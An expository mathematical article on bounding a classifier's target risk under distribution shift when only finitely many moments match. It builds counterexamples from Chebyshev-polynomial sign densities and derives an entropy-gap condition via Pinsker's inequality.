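# Bounding the error of a classifier under distribution shift when only finitely many moments match

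## Classifiers, distribution shift and moments

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as spam or not spam for an email, or favourable or unfavourable for a product review. Engineers usually fit a classifier to labelled examples and test it on further examples from the same source. In use, the inputs often come from a different source, a change statisticians call distribution shift, and good test results then guarantee little about performance on the new inputs. Domain adaptation is the branch of machine learning that deals with this problem. Theorists in this field study how large the error on new data can get, given some measurable similarity between the old and new inputs. One weak form of similarity is agreement in moments, meaning that a finite list of averages, such as means and mean squares, is nearly the same for both.

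Suppose a shop has a classifier that sorts book reviews into favourable and unfavourable, and wants to use it on reviews of kitchen appliances. The shop has plenty of kitchen reviews, but none are labelled. Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira (2007), in *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders*, explained that this situation is common because people express sentiment differently for different products, and labelling a collection for every product is impractical. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked with such reviews from Amazon. They counted one or two stars as negative and four or five as positive, dropped three-star reviews, and represented each review by the relative frequencies of 1,600 common words and word pairs. One unhappy book buyer in their data complained of "pedestrian writing" and weak plots, while a kitchen customer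 was returning a second deep fryer because its lid would not stay closed. Book reviews alone give a training algorithm little evidence that "defective" is a negative word.

Some notation makes the problem exact. An input $x$ is a vector of $N$ numbers, each between 0 and 1, so it is a point of the unit cube $[0,1]^N$. The source density $p$ describes how book reviews spread over the cube, and the target density $q$ does the same for kitchen reviews. (Word frequencies take isolated values, so a density is an idealisation in this example.) Each distribution has its own labelling function, $l_p$ or $l_q$, whose value at $x$ is the probability that the correct label is 1. Values strictly between 0 and 1 cover texts on which people disagree. A classifier $f$ outputs 0 or 1, and its misclassification risk on the target distribution is

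$$E_q|f-l_q| = \int |f(x)-l_q(x)|\,q(x)\,dx,$$

the probability that its label is wrong on a random kitchen review. The source risk $E_p|f-l_p|$ is the same quantity for books.

Under covariate shift the two labelling functions are equal: a given text would earn the same verdict in either department, and only the mix of texts changes. Without that assumption one needs some measure of how compatible the two labelling tasks are. Ben-David and colleagues use the joint error

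$$\lambda^* = \inf_{h\in\mathcal F}\left(E_p|h-l_p| + E_q|h-l_q|\right),$$

the smallest sum of source and target risk that any single classifier $h$ in the class $\mathcal F$ attains. For reviews they expected it to be small, since a classifier that gives good weight to every positive word and bad weight to every negative one should do well on all products. Nobody can check this from unlabelled kitchen reviews, however. As Ben-David and colleagues remark, anyone with enough target labels to estimate $\lambda^*$ accurately would not need to adapt a classifier from books in the first place.

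### The guarantee for one distribution

When training data and future data come from the same distribution, a classical theorem of Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis applies, which depends on how flexible the class of classifiers is. They measure flexibility by the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of points that can be placed so that the class can label them in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3. They can split the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but no line separates one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other pair, and every other arrangement of four points also has a split that no line can make. Linear classifiers on $N$ features have VC dimension $N+1$, or 1,601 for the review data.

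Zellinger, Moser and Saminger-Platz (2020), in *On generalization in moment-based domain adaptation*, give the theorem in the following form. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $k$ labelled inputs, every classifier in the class has a true risk that differs from its error rate on the sample by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac4k\left(d\log\frac{2ek}{d}+\log\frac4\delta\right)}.$$

The constants vary with the proof. The doctoral thesis *Moment-Based Domain Adaptation* (Zellinger, 2020) has an 8 in place of the first 4. For the review classifiers with $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is about 0.23 with a million labelled reviews and about 0.03 with a hundred million. With the 1,600 labelled reviews per product that Ben-David and colleagues had, it is 2.6, which is useless as a limit on a probability. Even in the setting it was designed for, the theorem is more useful for showing that sample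 size relative to flexibility matters than for providing usable numbers.

The proof shows what goes wrong under a shift. It starts with one classifier chosen before looking at any data. The classifier's error on each sampled input lies between 0 and 1, and the expected value of that error is the risk. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of $k$ such errors differs from the risk by $t$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2kt^2}$, which is 1.3 per cent for 1,000 inputs and $t=0.05$. A training algorithm picks its classifier after looking at the data, so the proof has to cover the whole class at once. This is possible because a class of VC dimension $d$ produces at most $(2ek/d)^d$ different labellings of $2k$ points when $2k$ is at least $d$. The logarithm of that limit is the first term in the bracket above.

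All of this holds for book reviews, but the expected error on them is not the risk of interest. The average error on book reviews converges to $E_p|f-l_p|$, and a million more reviews would make that estimate more precise but would not help estimate $E_q|f-l_q|$.

### What has to replace it

Something must now connect $p$ with $q$. An inequality of Ben-David and colleagues does this by limiting how far the target risk can exceed the source risk, in terms of the L1 distance $\|p-q\|_{L^1}=\int|p-q|$:

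$$E_q|f-l_q| - E_p|f-l_p| \;\le\; \lambda^* + \|p-q\|_{L^1}.$$

The proof compares $f$ with any other classifier $h$ in the class. The target risk of $f$ is at most the target risk of $h$ plus the rate at which $f$ and $h$ disagree on target inputs. Replacing target inputs with source inputs changes the disagreement rate by at most the L1 distance (half that distance is enough, since a disagreement counts as 0 or 1). On source inputs, $f$ and $h$ disagree only when one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their source risks. Choosing the $h$ with the smallest sum of source and target risks gives $\lambda^*$. Under covariate shift, a variant of the inequality has no $\lambda^*$ term.

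The L1 distance between two densities lies between 0 and 2. For example, the densities $p(x)=1$ and $q(x)=2x$ on $[0,1]$ have L1 distance $\int_0^1|1-2x|\,dx = 1/2$. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and it always equals half the L1 distance. In this example it is 1/4, attained by the event $x>1/2$, which has probability 1/2 under $p$ and 3/4 under $q$.

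We also need two quantities from information theory. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D(p\|q)=\int p\log(p/q)$ measures the information lost when $q$ is used in place of $p$. It is not symmetric. In the example, $D(p\|q)=1-\log 2\approx0.307$, while $D(q\|p)=\log 2-\tfrac12\approx0.193$. By Pinsker's inequality, the L1 distance is at most $\sqrt{2D}$, where $D$ is the divergence in either direction. The differential entropy $h(p)=-\int p\log p$ measures how spread out a density is. On the unit cube, a density's entropy is minus its divergence from the uniform density, so the uniform density has entropy 0 and every other density has negative entropy. The density $2x$, for example, has entropy of about $-0.193$, which is minus the second divergence above.

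A small L1 distance would therefore suffice, but for arbitrary distributions, finite samples do not allow an accurate estimate of it. Two finite samples drawn from densities almost surely have no point in common, so their empirical distributions are at the maximum L1 distance of 2, even when both samples come from the same density. Using the inequality therefore requires an indirect way to estimate or bound the L1 distance.

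### Moments

A moment is the expected value of a monomial or polynomial in the input's coordinates. The moment order $m$ is the highest degree in the list under comparison. For the uniform density on $[0,1]$ the first two moments are

$$\int_0^1 x\,dx=\tfrac12,\qquad \int_0^1 x^2\,dx=\tfrac13,$$

and for the density $2x$ they are

$$\int_0^1 x\cdot 2x\,dx=\tfrac23,\qquad \int_0^1 x^2\cdot 2x\,dx=\tfrac12.$$

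The variance is the second moment minus the square of the first, which gives 1/12 for the uniform density and 1/18 for the other. Let $\mu_p$ and $\mu_q$ be the vectors of the chosen moments of $p$ and $q$. We can measure their disagreement by $\|\mu_p-\mu_q\|_1$, the sum of the absolute differences, which here is $1/6+1/6=1/3$.

With several coordinates, there are also mixed moments, such as the expected value of $x_1x_2$, which reflects how the two features vary together. There are $\binom{N+m}{m}-1$ monomials of degree 1 to $m$ in $N$ coordinates, so the 1,600 review features have 1,282,400 moments up to order 2. Keeping only powers of single coordinates reduces this to 3,200.

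Unlike the L1 distance, a moment is easy to estimate, and the estimate needs no labels. A monomial in numbers between 0 and 1 also lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to its sample average. Five thousand unlabelled inputs, about what Ben-David and colleagues had for each product, are enough to estimate any single moment to within 0.02 with probability 96 per cent. About 22,200 inputs are enough to estimate all 1,282,400 moments that closely at once, with probability 95 per cent. Most word frequencies are far below 0.02, so in the review example one would rescale them first. But $\|\mu_p-\mu_q\|_1$ sums the differences between moments, so the estimation errors can add up too, which is a practical reason for using few moments.

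### How weak the assumption is

One reason to assume only that finitely many moments nearly agree is that moments are easy to estimate. Another is that, on a bounded domain, distributions that are close in almost any other sense also satisfy this assumption. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics*, collected ten distances between probability distributions and the inequalities that connect them. The table gives several of these distances for the densities $1$ and $2x$. The cumulative distribution function, which is the probability of a value at or below $x$, is $x$ for the uniform density and $x^2$ for the other.

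| Distance | What it measures | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Largest difference in the probability of any event | 0.250 |
| Hellinger | Root of the integrated squared difference between the square roots of the densities | 0.338 |
| Kolmogorov | Largest vertical gap between the cumulative distribution functions | 0.250 |
| Wasserstein | Area between the cumulative distribution functions | 0.167 |
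| Lévy | Smallest shift, allowed both sideways and up or down, that brings one cumulative distribution function within reach of the other | 0.125 |

The Lévy distance is the weakest in this table. Gibbs and Su list inequalities showing that it is at most the Kolmogorov distance and at most the total variation distance, and that its square is at most the Wasserstein distance. Total variation is at most the Hellinger distance, whose square is at most the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Two distributions on the line that are close in any of these senses are therefore also close in Lévy distance.

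Zellinger and colleagues add the last link. For densities on $[0,1]$ and moments up to order $m\ge2$, they prove that there are constants $C_L$ and $M_L$ such that, whenever the Lévy distance $d_L$ is at most $M_L$,

$$\|\mu_p-\mu_q\|_1\le C_L\, d_L^{\,1/(2m+2)}.$$

This bound gives a poor rate. At order 5 the exponent is 1/12, so the Lévy distance has to shrink by a factor of 4,096 to halve the right-hand side. On $[0,1]$, integration by parts gives a much better bound. The $n$-th moments differ by at most $n$ times the Wasserstein distance, which on this interval is at most three times the Lévy distance. Both bounds show that the moments converge as the Lévy distance goes to zero, and a similar result holds in several dimensions. If a sequence of distributions on the unit cube converges weakly, meaning that the expected value of every continuous function converges, then its moments converge,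 because monomials are continuous.

Two distributions can have close moments without being close in the Wasserstein or total variation sense. A theorem that assumes only close moments therefore covers users who have made two distributions close in either of those senses, as well as those who have compared only a few averages. For example, Zellinger, Lughofer and colleagues (2017), in *Central Moment Discrepancy (CMD) for Domain-Invariant Representation Learning*, trained neural networks with a penalty on differences between moments, and many other methods are similar.

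### The moment adaptation problem

Because this assumption is so weak, close moments alone do not bound the target risk. Zellinger and colleagues call the resulting question the moment adaptation problem. It involves a source density $p$ and a target density $q$ on $[0,1]^N$, labelling functions $l_p$ and $l_q$, and a class of classifiers $f$ with finite VC dimension. The task is to find further conditions on $p$ and $q$ under which a small source risk $E_p|f-l_p|$, a small difference $\|\mu_p-\mu_q\|_1$ between finitely many moments, and a small joint error $\lambda^*$ together ensure that the target risk $E_q|f-l_q|$ is small. In practice, the source risk and the moments are estimated from samples, so a full answer must also account for sampling error. Given the inequality of Ben-David and colleagues, it would be enough to find conditions under which densities with close moments are also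 close in L1 distance.

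## Why matching finitely many moments is not enough

Two densities can agree in every moment up to a chosen order and still have disjoint supports. A classifier may then be right on every source input and wrong on every target input, even though these moments match. This can happen because the target risk depends on the L1 distance between the densities, which the matching moments do not control. The proof of the inequality of Ben-David and colleagues shows where that distance enters and how much of it is needed.

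### From L1 distance to target risk

The proof compares the trained classifier $f$ with another classifier $h$ in the class. The L1 distance enters only where $E_p|f-h|$, the rate at which the two disagree on source inputs, takes the place of $E_q|f-h|$, the rate on target inputs. Both classifiers output 0 or 1, so $|f-h|$ equals 1 on some set $D$ and 0 elsewhere. Hence

$$E_q|f-h|-E_p|f-h|=\int_D(q-p)\;\le\;\int_{\{q>p\}}(q-p)=\tfrac12\|p-q\|_{L^1}.$$

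The last equality holds because both densities integrate to 1. Whatever $q$ has in excess of $p$ in some places, $p$ must have in excess of $q$ in others, and the two excesses add up to the L1 distance. The inequality therefore holds with half the L1 distance:

$$E_q|f-l_q|\;\le\;E_p|f-l_p|+\tfrac12\|p-q\|_{L^1}+\lambda^*.$$

Ben-David and colleagues also prove a form of the bound that replaces the joint error $\lambda^*$ with the average difference between the labelling functions, $E_p|l_p-l_q|$ or $E_q|l_p-l_q|$, whichever is smaller. Under covariate shift this term is zero, so the bound is the source risk plus a distance. They use the full L1 distance here too, while Tian's (2024) course slides, *Lecture 2*, use the total variation distance, which is half as large. The slides also compare the trained classifier with the best one for the target. The total variation distance appears twice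 in that comparison, once for moving the trained classifier's risk from source to target and once for moving the best target classifier's risk back to the source.

The derivation uses only the probabilities of the sets $D$ on which two classifiers in the class disagree, whereas the L1 distance takes account of every event. Ben-David and colleagues consider the L1 distance too strict for this reason, and replace it with a divergence that takes the largest difference in probability over these disagreement sets. If the class has finite VC dimension, unlabelled samples are enough to estimate this divergence.

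### The largest gap for a fixed classifier

An upper bound might simply be loose, in which case a large L1 distance would do no harm. A lemma of Zellinger and colleagues rules this out if the labels can be anything. Fix a classifier $f$ and let one labelling function $l$ serve for both distributions. Then

$$\max_{l}\Big|E_q|f-l|-E_p|f-l|\Big|=\tfrac12\|p-q\|_{L^1},$$

where the maximum runs over all functions $l$ from the cube to $[0,1]$.

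To prove it, write $g=|f-l|$, which takes values between 0 and 1. The gap between the risks is $\int g\,(q-p)$. This integral is largest when $g$ is 1 wherever $q>p$ and 0 everywhere else, and its value is then $\int_{\{q>p\}}(q-p)$, half the L1 distance. By the same reasoning with $p$ and $q$ exchanged, it is never below minus that value. (The published proof bounds the gap by a multiple of $\int(p-q)$, which is zero. Keeping only the positive part of the difference, as here, repairs the step.)

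To reach the maximum, let the labelling function $l$ agree with $f$ wherever $p\ge q$ and disagree with it wherever $q>p$. The classifier is then wrong exactly where the target density exceeds the source density. If the source density is $1$ and the target density is $2x$ on $[0,1]$, the classifier is right below 1/2 and wrong above it. The source risk is 1/2 and the target risk is 3/4, so the gap is 1/4, which is half the L1 distance of 1/2.

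So someone who knows nothing about the labels needs a small L1 distance, and no weaker form of closeness is enough. But the worst labelling function depends on $f$, $p$ and $q$, and the lemma doesn't limit its complexity. If it is very complicated, the class may contain no classifier that fits it closely, in which case $\lambda^*$ is large and the inequality doesn't guarantee a small error. A convincing counterexample therefore needs densities with equal moments, a large L1 distance and a fairly simple labelling rule.

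### Two densities with the same moments and no overlap

Two distributions can have the same mean without overlapping. Suppose one density is 2 on the outer quarters of $[0,1]$ and zero elsewhere, and the other is 2 on the middle half and zero elsewhere. Both have mean 1/2, but their variances are 0.146 and 0.021. Adding a third breakpoint and moving the other two makes the second moments match as well. In general, $n$ breakpoints match the first $n-1$ moments if they are placed at the roots of the degree-$n$ Chebyshev polynomial of the second kind, rescaled to $[0,1]$.

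The Chebyshev polynomial of the second kind of degree $n$ is the polynomial $U_n$ with $U_n(\cos\theta)=\sin((n+1)\theta)/\sin\theta$. For example, $U_3(t)=8t^3-4t$. For a moment order $m$, let $s(x)$ be the sign of $U_{m+1}(2x-1)$ on $[0,1]$, and set

$$p=1+s,\qquad q=1-s.$$

At every point of the interval, one density equals 2 and the other equals 0, so their L1 distance is 2, the largest possible. They have the same moments up to order $m$ provided that $\int_0^1 r(x)\,s(x)\,dx=0$ for every polynomial $r$ of degree at most $m$.

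That fact is well known in approximation theory. A short proof appears in *Dimension-Free Iteration Complexity of Finite Sum Optimization Problems* (2016), a study of how many steps optimisation algorithms need. Substitute $x=(1+\cos\theta)/2$. The integral becomes

$$\tfrac12\int_0^\pi r\!\left(\tfrac{1+\cos\theta}{2}\right)\sin\theta\;\sigma(\theta)\,d\theta,\qquad \sigma(\theta)=\operatorname{sgn}\sin((m+2)\theta).$$

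The factor in front of $\sigma$ is a sum of terms $\sin j\theta$ with $j$ between 1 and $m+1$, and $\sigma$ is a square wave that repeats every $2\pi/(m+2)$. Shifting the variable in $\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}e^{-ij\theta}\sigma(\theta)\,d\theta$ by one period of the wave leaves the integral unchanged, since it runs over a full circle, but also multiplies it by $e^{-2\pi ij/(m+2)}$. This multiplier is not 1 for any of these $j$, so the integral is zero. The printed proof drops the sign function halfway through, but the argument works with it in place. Solyanik (2026), in *On best approximation and estimates of Bohr–Favard type on the sphere*, obtains the same result from the Fourier series of the square wave, whose lowest frequency, $m+2$, is too high for the wave to correlate with any of the sine terms.

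The breakpoints are $\tfrac12\left(1+\cos\tfrac{j\pi}{m+2}\right)$ for $j=1,\dots,m+1$. With $m=2$ they are 0.146, 0.5 and 0.854, and the table gives what each piece contributes.

| Interval | Density that is positive there | Probability | Contribution to the mean | Contribution to the second moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.146 | $q$ | 0.293 | 0.021 | 0.002 |
| 0.146 to 0.5 | $p$ | 0.707 | 0.229 | 0.081 |
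| 0.5 to 0.854 | $q$ | 0.707 | 0.479 | 0.331 |
| 0.854 to 1 | $p$ | 0.293 | 0.271 | 0.252 |

The densities $p$ and $q$ both have mean 1/2 and second moment 1/3, the same as the uniform density. But the third moment is 17/64 for $p$ and 15/64 for $q$.

Now let the correct label be 0 wherever $p$ is positive and 1 wherever $q$ is positive. Both distributions share this labelling rule, so this is covariate shift. The constant classifier that always outputs 0 has source risk 0 and target risk 1. The labelling rule is just the sign of a cubic polynomial. Signs of polynomials of degree at most 3 form a class of VC dimension 4, and this class contains both the constant classifier and the correct rule, so $\lambda^*=0$. The target risk can therefore be 1 even when every quantity in the moment adaptation problem takes its most favourable value.

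The joint error $\lambda^*$ depends on the choice of class. It would be 1 if the class contained only the two constant classifiers, and 0.586 if it contained the classifiers that split the interval at a single point. In both cases, someone able to compute $\lambda^*$ would see part of the problem.

The shift is easy to detect from unlabelled data using something other than the first two moments. Ben-David and colleagues estimate their divergence by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, and in this example the sign of a cubic separates them without error. The third moment would also reveal the shift, although in raw powers the difference is only 1/32, and for the corresponding pair with $m=5$ the sixth moments differ by just 1/2048. Zellinger and colleagues instead use Legendre polynomials, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the uniform density. The averages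 of the cubic one, $\sqrt7\,(20x^3-30x^2+12x-1)$, under $p$ and $q$ differ by 1.65, which a few dozen inputs would be enough to detect. But adding the third moment to the list does not solve the problem, because a new pair of densities, with four breakpoints, agrees in that moment too.

The example does not depend on starting from a uniform density either. Solyanik proves that for any integrable weight $w$ that is positive almost everywhere on an interval, there is a polynomial of degree $m+1$ whose sign $s$ satisfies $\int r\,s\,w=0$ for all polynomials $r$ of degree at most $m$. This polynomial minimizes $\int|u|\,w$ over all polynomials $u$ of degree $m+1$ with leading coefficient 1. Adding a small multiple of $r$ to it changes that integral at the rate $\int r\,s\,w$, which must be zero at a minimum. So for any positive density $w$ on an interval, the densities $w(1+s)$ and $w(1-s)$ have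 the same first $m$ moments as $w$ and do not overlap.

Adding more features does not help either. On the cube $[0,1]^N$, let $p=1+s(x_1)$ and $q=1-s(x_1)$, with every other coordinate uniform and independent. Each mixed moment up to order $m$ contains $x_1$ to a power of at most $m$, so $p$ and $q$ have the same mixed moments up to that order, including the 1,282,400 moments up to order 2 in the review example. Their central moments up to order $m$ also match, because they are functions of the ordinary moments up to the same order.

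For any $c$ between 0 and 1, the densities $1+cs$ and $1-cs$ share their first $m$ moments and have L1 distance $2c$. Two densities with the same first $m$ moments can therefore have any possible L1 distance. Another quantity must separate harmless pairs from harmful ones. Entropy is a candidate, since $1+s$ has entropy $-\log 2$ while the uniform density, with the same first $m$ moments, has entropy 0.

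### What the moments do determine

The moment problem, which mathematicians have studied since the nineteenth century, asks whether a given list of numbers is the list of moments of some distribution, and whether of only one. On a bounded interval, the complete infinite list determines the distribution, because polynomials approximate every continuous function there and the moments therefore fix the expected value of every continuous function. On an unbounded range, even the complete list may not determine the distribution. Stieltjes found that multiplying the standard lognormal density by $1+\sin(2\pi\log x)$ leaves every moment unchanged. His example is related to the one above, but the difference between the two densities changes sign infinitely many times.

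For a finite list, the classical answer concerns the cumulative distribution function. Suppose $F$ and $G$ are the cumulative distribution functions of two distributions on the line with the same moments up to order $2k$. From these moments alone one can compute polynomials $P_0,\dots,P_k$, of degrees 0 to $k$, that are uncorrelated in the sense that $P_iP_j$ has expected value 0 for $i\ne j$, while each $P_j^2$ has expected value 1. The Chebyshev-Markov-Stieltjes inequalities then imply

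$$|F(x)-G(x)|\;\le\;\frac{1}{P_0(x)^2+P_1(x)^2+\dots+P_k(x)^2}.$$

The proof bounds the step function that is 1 up to $x$ and 0 afterwards with two polynomials of degree $2k$, one above it and one below. The moments fix the expected values of both polynomials. $F(x)$ and $G(x)$ both lie between these two expected values, whose difference is the right-hand side. Sandwiching polynomials for classifiers use the same technique. For mean 0 and variance 1, the right-hand side is $1/(1+x^2)$. Two such distributions can therefore differ by at most 0.1 in the probability of a value up to 3, but at $x=0$ the bound is 1, which holds for any two distributions.

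*Moments Determine the Tail of a Distribution (But Not Much Else)* (Lindsay and Basak, 2000) shows that matching moments constrains the tails of a distribution much more than its centre. It bounds how much the probability of a value up to $x$ can differ between two distributions that share their first moments with the standard normal. With four matched moments, the bound is 0.024 at $x=3$ and 0.003 at $x=5$, and it shrinks like $x^{-4}$ for large $x$. At the centre, it shrinks slowly as more moments match, and is still 0.22 at $x=0$ after 60 moments. The bound is sharp, since there are two distributions with those 60 moments whose probabilities of a value up to 0 differ by almost 0.22.

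The ends of a bounded interval behave much like tails. For distributions that share the first 20 moments of the uniform density on $[0,1]$, the limit is 0.008 at either end and 0.136 in the middle. The limit in the middle falls roughly like $\pi/m$, where $m$ is the number of matched moments.

The alternating densities stay within these limits and come close to them. At the $j$-th breakpoint their cumulative distribution functions differ by

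$$\tan\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2(m+2)}\right)\sin\!\left(\frac{j\pi}{m+2}\right),$$

as one finds by adding up the lengths of the pieces with alternating signs. The Kolmogorov distance, the largest such difference, is thus at most $\tan(\pi/(2m+4))$, and equal to it when $m$ is even. Mass that one density lacks on a short piece it makes up for on the next, so neither ever gets far ahead. As $m$ grows, both densities converge weakly to the uniform density, although their L1 distance stays at 2 throughout.

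For the Wasserstein distance, the area between the cumulative distribution functions, there is a bound that holds for all pairs of distributions on $[0,1]$ with the same first $m$ moments. The Wasserstein distance equals the largest difference in expected value that the two distributions give to any function $v$ with slope at most 1. Subtracting a polynomial $r$ of degree at most $m$ from $v$ does not change that difference, since both distributions give $r$ the same expected value. The difference is therefore at most twice the largest value of $|v-r|$. How small this can be follows from a theorem of Jean Favard that Solyanik quotes: a function of period $2\pi$ with slope at most 1 lies within $\pi/(2n)$ of some trigonometric polynomial of degree below $n$. The function $v\big((1+\cos\theta)/2\big)$ has slope at most 1/2, and trigonometric polynomials in $\cos\theta$ are ordinary polynomials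 in $x$, so with $n=m+1$ the error is at most $\pi/(4(m+1))$. Hence

$$W(p,q)\le\frac{\pi}{2(m+1)}.$$

In the example, the Wasserstein distance is $\tfrac{m+2}{4}\tan^2\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2(m+2)}\big)$, or about $0.62/(m+2)$ for large $m$, so no bound can shrink faster than $1/m$. The bound above is about three times this distance at $m=2$, and the ratio falls towards 2.5 as $m$ grows.

| Moment order $m$ | Total variation distance in the example | Kolmogorov distance in the example | Wasserstein distance in the example | Upper bound on the Wasserstein distance of any pair |
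|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.414 | 0.172 | 0.524 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.223 | 0.091 | 0.262 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.132 | 0.052 | 0.143 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.072 | 0.028 | 0.075 |

Matched moments thus guarantee nearly equal averages for functions that vary slowly. If the classifier $f$ is constant and the labelling function $l$ has slope at most $L$, then the error $|f-l|$ also has slope at most $L$, and the source and target risks differ by at most $\pi L/(2(m+1))$. This bound does not apply in the example because the label jumps at each of the $m+1$ breakpoints. Matched moments give more control over the risk when the classifier has a single cut-off and the label also changes only once, because the risk then depends on the cumulative distribution functions at only two points.

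No useful bound on the Kolmogorov distance holds for every list of moments. Suppose one density has 90 per cent of its mass in a narrow spike just to the left of 1/2, and the other has the same spike just to the right. If the spikes are close enough together, a slight adjustment to the remaining 10 per cent, spread over the interval, makes the first $m$ moments equal. The Wasserstein distance is then tiny, but the cumulative distribution functions differ by about 0.9 at 1/2. A classifier that cuts at 1/2, when it should have cut just to one side of both spikes, gets nearly everything wrong on one of the two distributions. Zellinger and colleagues, citing Lindsay and Basak, also note that even the weaker Kolmogorov distance can be very large when only the moments agree. They add that the literature on the moment problem deals mostly with one dimension and that bounds for several features at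 once are scarce.

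## The entropy condition

The alternating densities $1+s$ and $1-s$ share their first $m$ moments with the uniform density, but their entropy is lower by $\log 2$. Zellinger and colleagues base their condition on this kind of difference, admitting only densities whose entropy is close to the maximum their moments allow. Two such densities with equal moments are close in L1 distance because both are close to the density that attains this maximum.

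### The density with the largest entropy

Let $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_k$ be the polynomials whose expected values we compare, and let $\mu_p$ be the vector of those values under $p$. Many densities on the cube have these moments. The maximum-entropy density $p^*$ is the one among them with the largest differential entropy. The principle of maximum entropy recommends it to anyone who knows the moments and nothing else, since every other choice is more concentrated than the moments require. It always has the form

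$$p^*(x)=c(\lambda)\exp\big(\lambda_1\phi_1(x)+\dots+\lambda_k\phi_k(x)\big),$$

where $c(\lambda)$ makes the integral equal to 1. The densities of this form are an exponential family. On $[0,1]$, fixing only the mean gives an exponential curve cut off at both ends. Fixing the mean and the second moment gives a piece of a normal density, or a U-shaped curve if the variance is large.

Zellinger derives the existence of $p^*$ from the fact that the moments of a density lie in the interior of the set of attainable moment vectors. One can also argue directly, by looking for the parameters that minimise

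$$G(\lambda)=\log\int \exp\big(\lambda\cdot(\phi(x)-\mu_p)\big)\,dx.$$

The gradient of $G$ is the difference between the moments of the family member with parameters $\lambda$ and the moments of $p$, so the two sets of moments agree at a minimum. The matrix of second derivatives of $G$ is the covariance matrix of the $\phi_j$ under that family member. It is positive definite because no combination of the $\phi_j$ is constant, so $G$ is strictly convex and has at most one minimum. To see that a minimum exists, take any direction $\lambda$. The polynomial $\lambda\cdot(\phi-\mu_p)$ has average 0 under $p$ and is not constant, so it is positive on some part of the cube, and $G$ grows without limit in that direction. Since $G$ is convex, standard software can minimise it and so find the matching family member when $k$ is moderate.

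It remains to show that this family member really has the largest entropy. Its logarithm is a constant plus a combination of the $\phi_j$, so $\log p^*$ has the same expected value under $p$ as under $p^*$. Therefore

$$D(p\|p^*)=-h(p)-\int p\log p^* = -h(p)-\int p^*\log p^* = h(p^*)-h(p).$$

A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two densities are equal. So $p^*$ has more entropy than any other density with these moments. Çadırcı and Singull (2026), in *A New Estimator of Kullback-Leibler Divergence via Shannon Entropy*, give the same proof for densities on the whole space with a fixed mean and covariance matrix, where $p^*$ is the normal density.

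The same step works for any other member $r$ of the exponential family, whose logarithm is also a combination of the $\phi_j$, and gives

$$D(p\|r)=D(p\|p^*)+D(p^*\|r).$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $r=p^*$, so $p^*$ is also the member of the family closest to $p$ in Kullback-Leibler divergence. Information theorists call $p^*$ the information projection of $p$ onto the family.

The density $2x$ on $[0,1]$ has mean 2/3. The maximum-entropy density on $[0,1]$ with this mean is approximately $0.284\,e^{2.149x}$. Its entropy is $-0.173$, compared with $-0.193$ for $2x$, so the divergence between them is about 0.02.

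### From entropy to L1 distance

Pinsker's inequality, $\|p-q\|_{L^1}\le\sqrt{2D(p\|q)}$, has a short proof. Let $A$ be the set where $p>q$, and let $a$ and $b$ be its probabilities under $p$ and $q$. The L1 distance is $2(a-b)$. Merging all points of $A$ into one outcome and all other points into another can only reduce the divergence, so

$$D(p\|q)\;\ge\; a\log\frac ab+(1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

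The right-hand side is 0 at $b=a$. If we subtract $2(a-b)^2$ from it, the derivative in $b$ is $(b-a)\left(\frac{1}{b(1-b)}-4\right)$. Since $b(1-b)$ is at most 1/4, this derivative is never positive for $b<a$, so the difference never decreases as $b$ falls below $a$. The divergence is therefore at least $2(a-b)^2$, which is half the square of the L1 distance. In the example with $2x$, the inequality limits the L1 distance to 0.20, and the true value is 0.13.

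Now suppose that both $p$ and $q$ have an entropy within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum for their moments. The triangle inequality takes us from $p$ to $p^*$, on to $q^*$, and then to $q$:

$$\|p-q\|_{L^1}\le\|p-p^*\|_{L^1}+\|p^*-q^*\|_{L^1}+\|q^*-q\|_{L^1}.$$

By Pinsker's inequality, the two outer terms are at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ each, which together make $\sqrt{8\varepsilon}$. This is the entropy-gap bound of Zellinger and colleagues:

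$$\|p-q\|_{L^1}\le\sqrt{2D(p^*\|q^*)}+\sqrt{8\varepsilon}.$$

If the moments agree exactly, then $p^*=q^*$ and only $\sqrt{8\varepsilon}$ is left. Since half the L1 distance is enough to bound the target risk, we get

$$E_q|f-l_q|\le E_p|f-l_p|+\lambda^*+\sqrt{\tfrac12D(p^*\|q^*)}+\sqrt{2\varepsilon}.$$

The entropy gap $\varepsilon$ measures how much information is lost by keeping only the moments. Predicting inputs with $p^*$ when they come from $p$ gives an average logarithmic loss exactly $D(p\|p^*)$ higher than predicting them with $p$. For the alternating density $1+s$, the maximum-entropy density is uniform and the gap is $\log 2\approx0.693$ nats, which is one bit. The moments leave out exactly that bit, which is whether the input lies where $s=1$ or where $s=-1$.

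The term $\sqrt{8\varepsilon}$ is then about 2.35, more than the L1 distance of 2 between $1+s$ and $1-s$, so the bound is vacuous here, as it must be. The weaker versions $1+cs$ and $1-cs$, with $c$ between 0 and 1, show how sharp the bound is. Their maximum-entropy density is also uniform, and their gap is $\tfrac12(1+c)\log(1+c)+\tfrac12(1-c)\log(1-c)$.

| $c$ | Entropy gap $\varepsilon$ | $\sqrt{8\varepsilon}$ | True L1 distance |
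|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0050 | 0.2002 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.131 | 1.023 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.693 | 2.355 | 2 |

For small $c$ the gap is close to $c^2/2$, and the bound is almost exact. It would therefore fail with a constant smaller than 8, or with a function that shrinks faster than the square root. For example, suppose that $c=0.1$ and that the correct label is 0 where $s$ is positive and 1 where it is negative. The classifier that always outputs 0 then has source risk 0.45 and target risk 0.55, so an entropy gap of 0.005 nats permits the risk to rise by ten percentage points.

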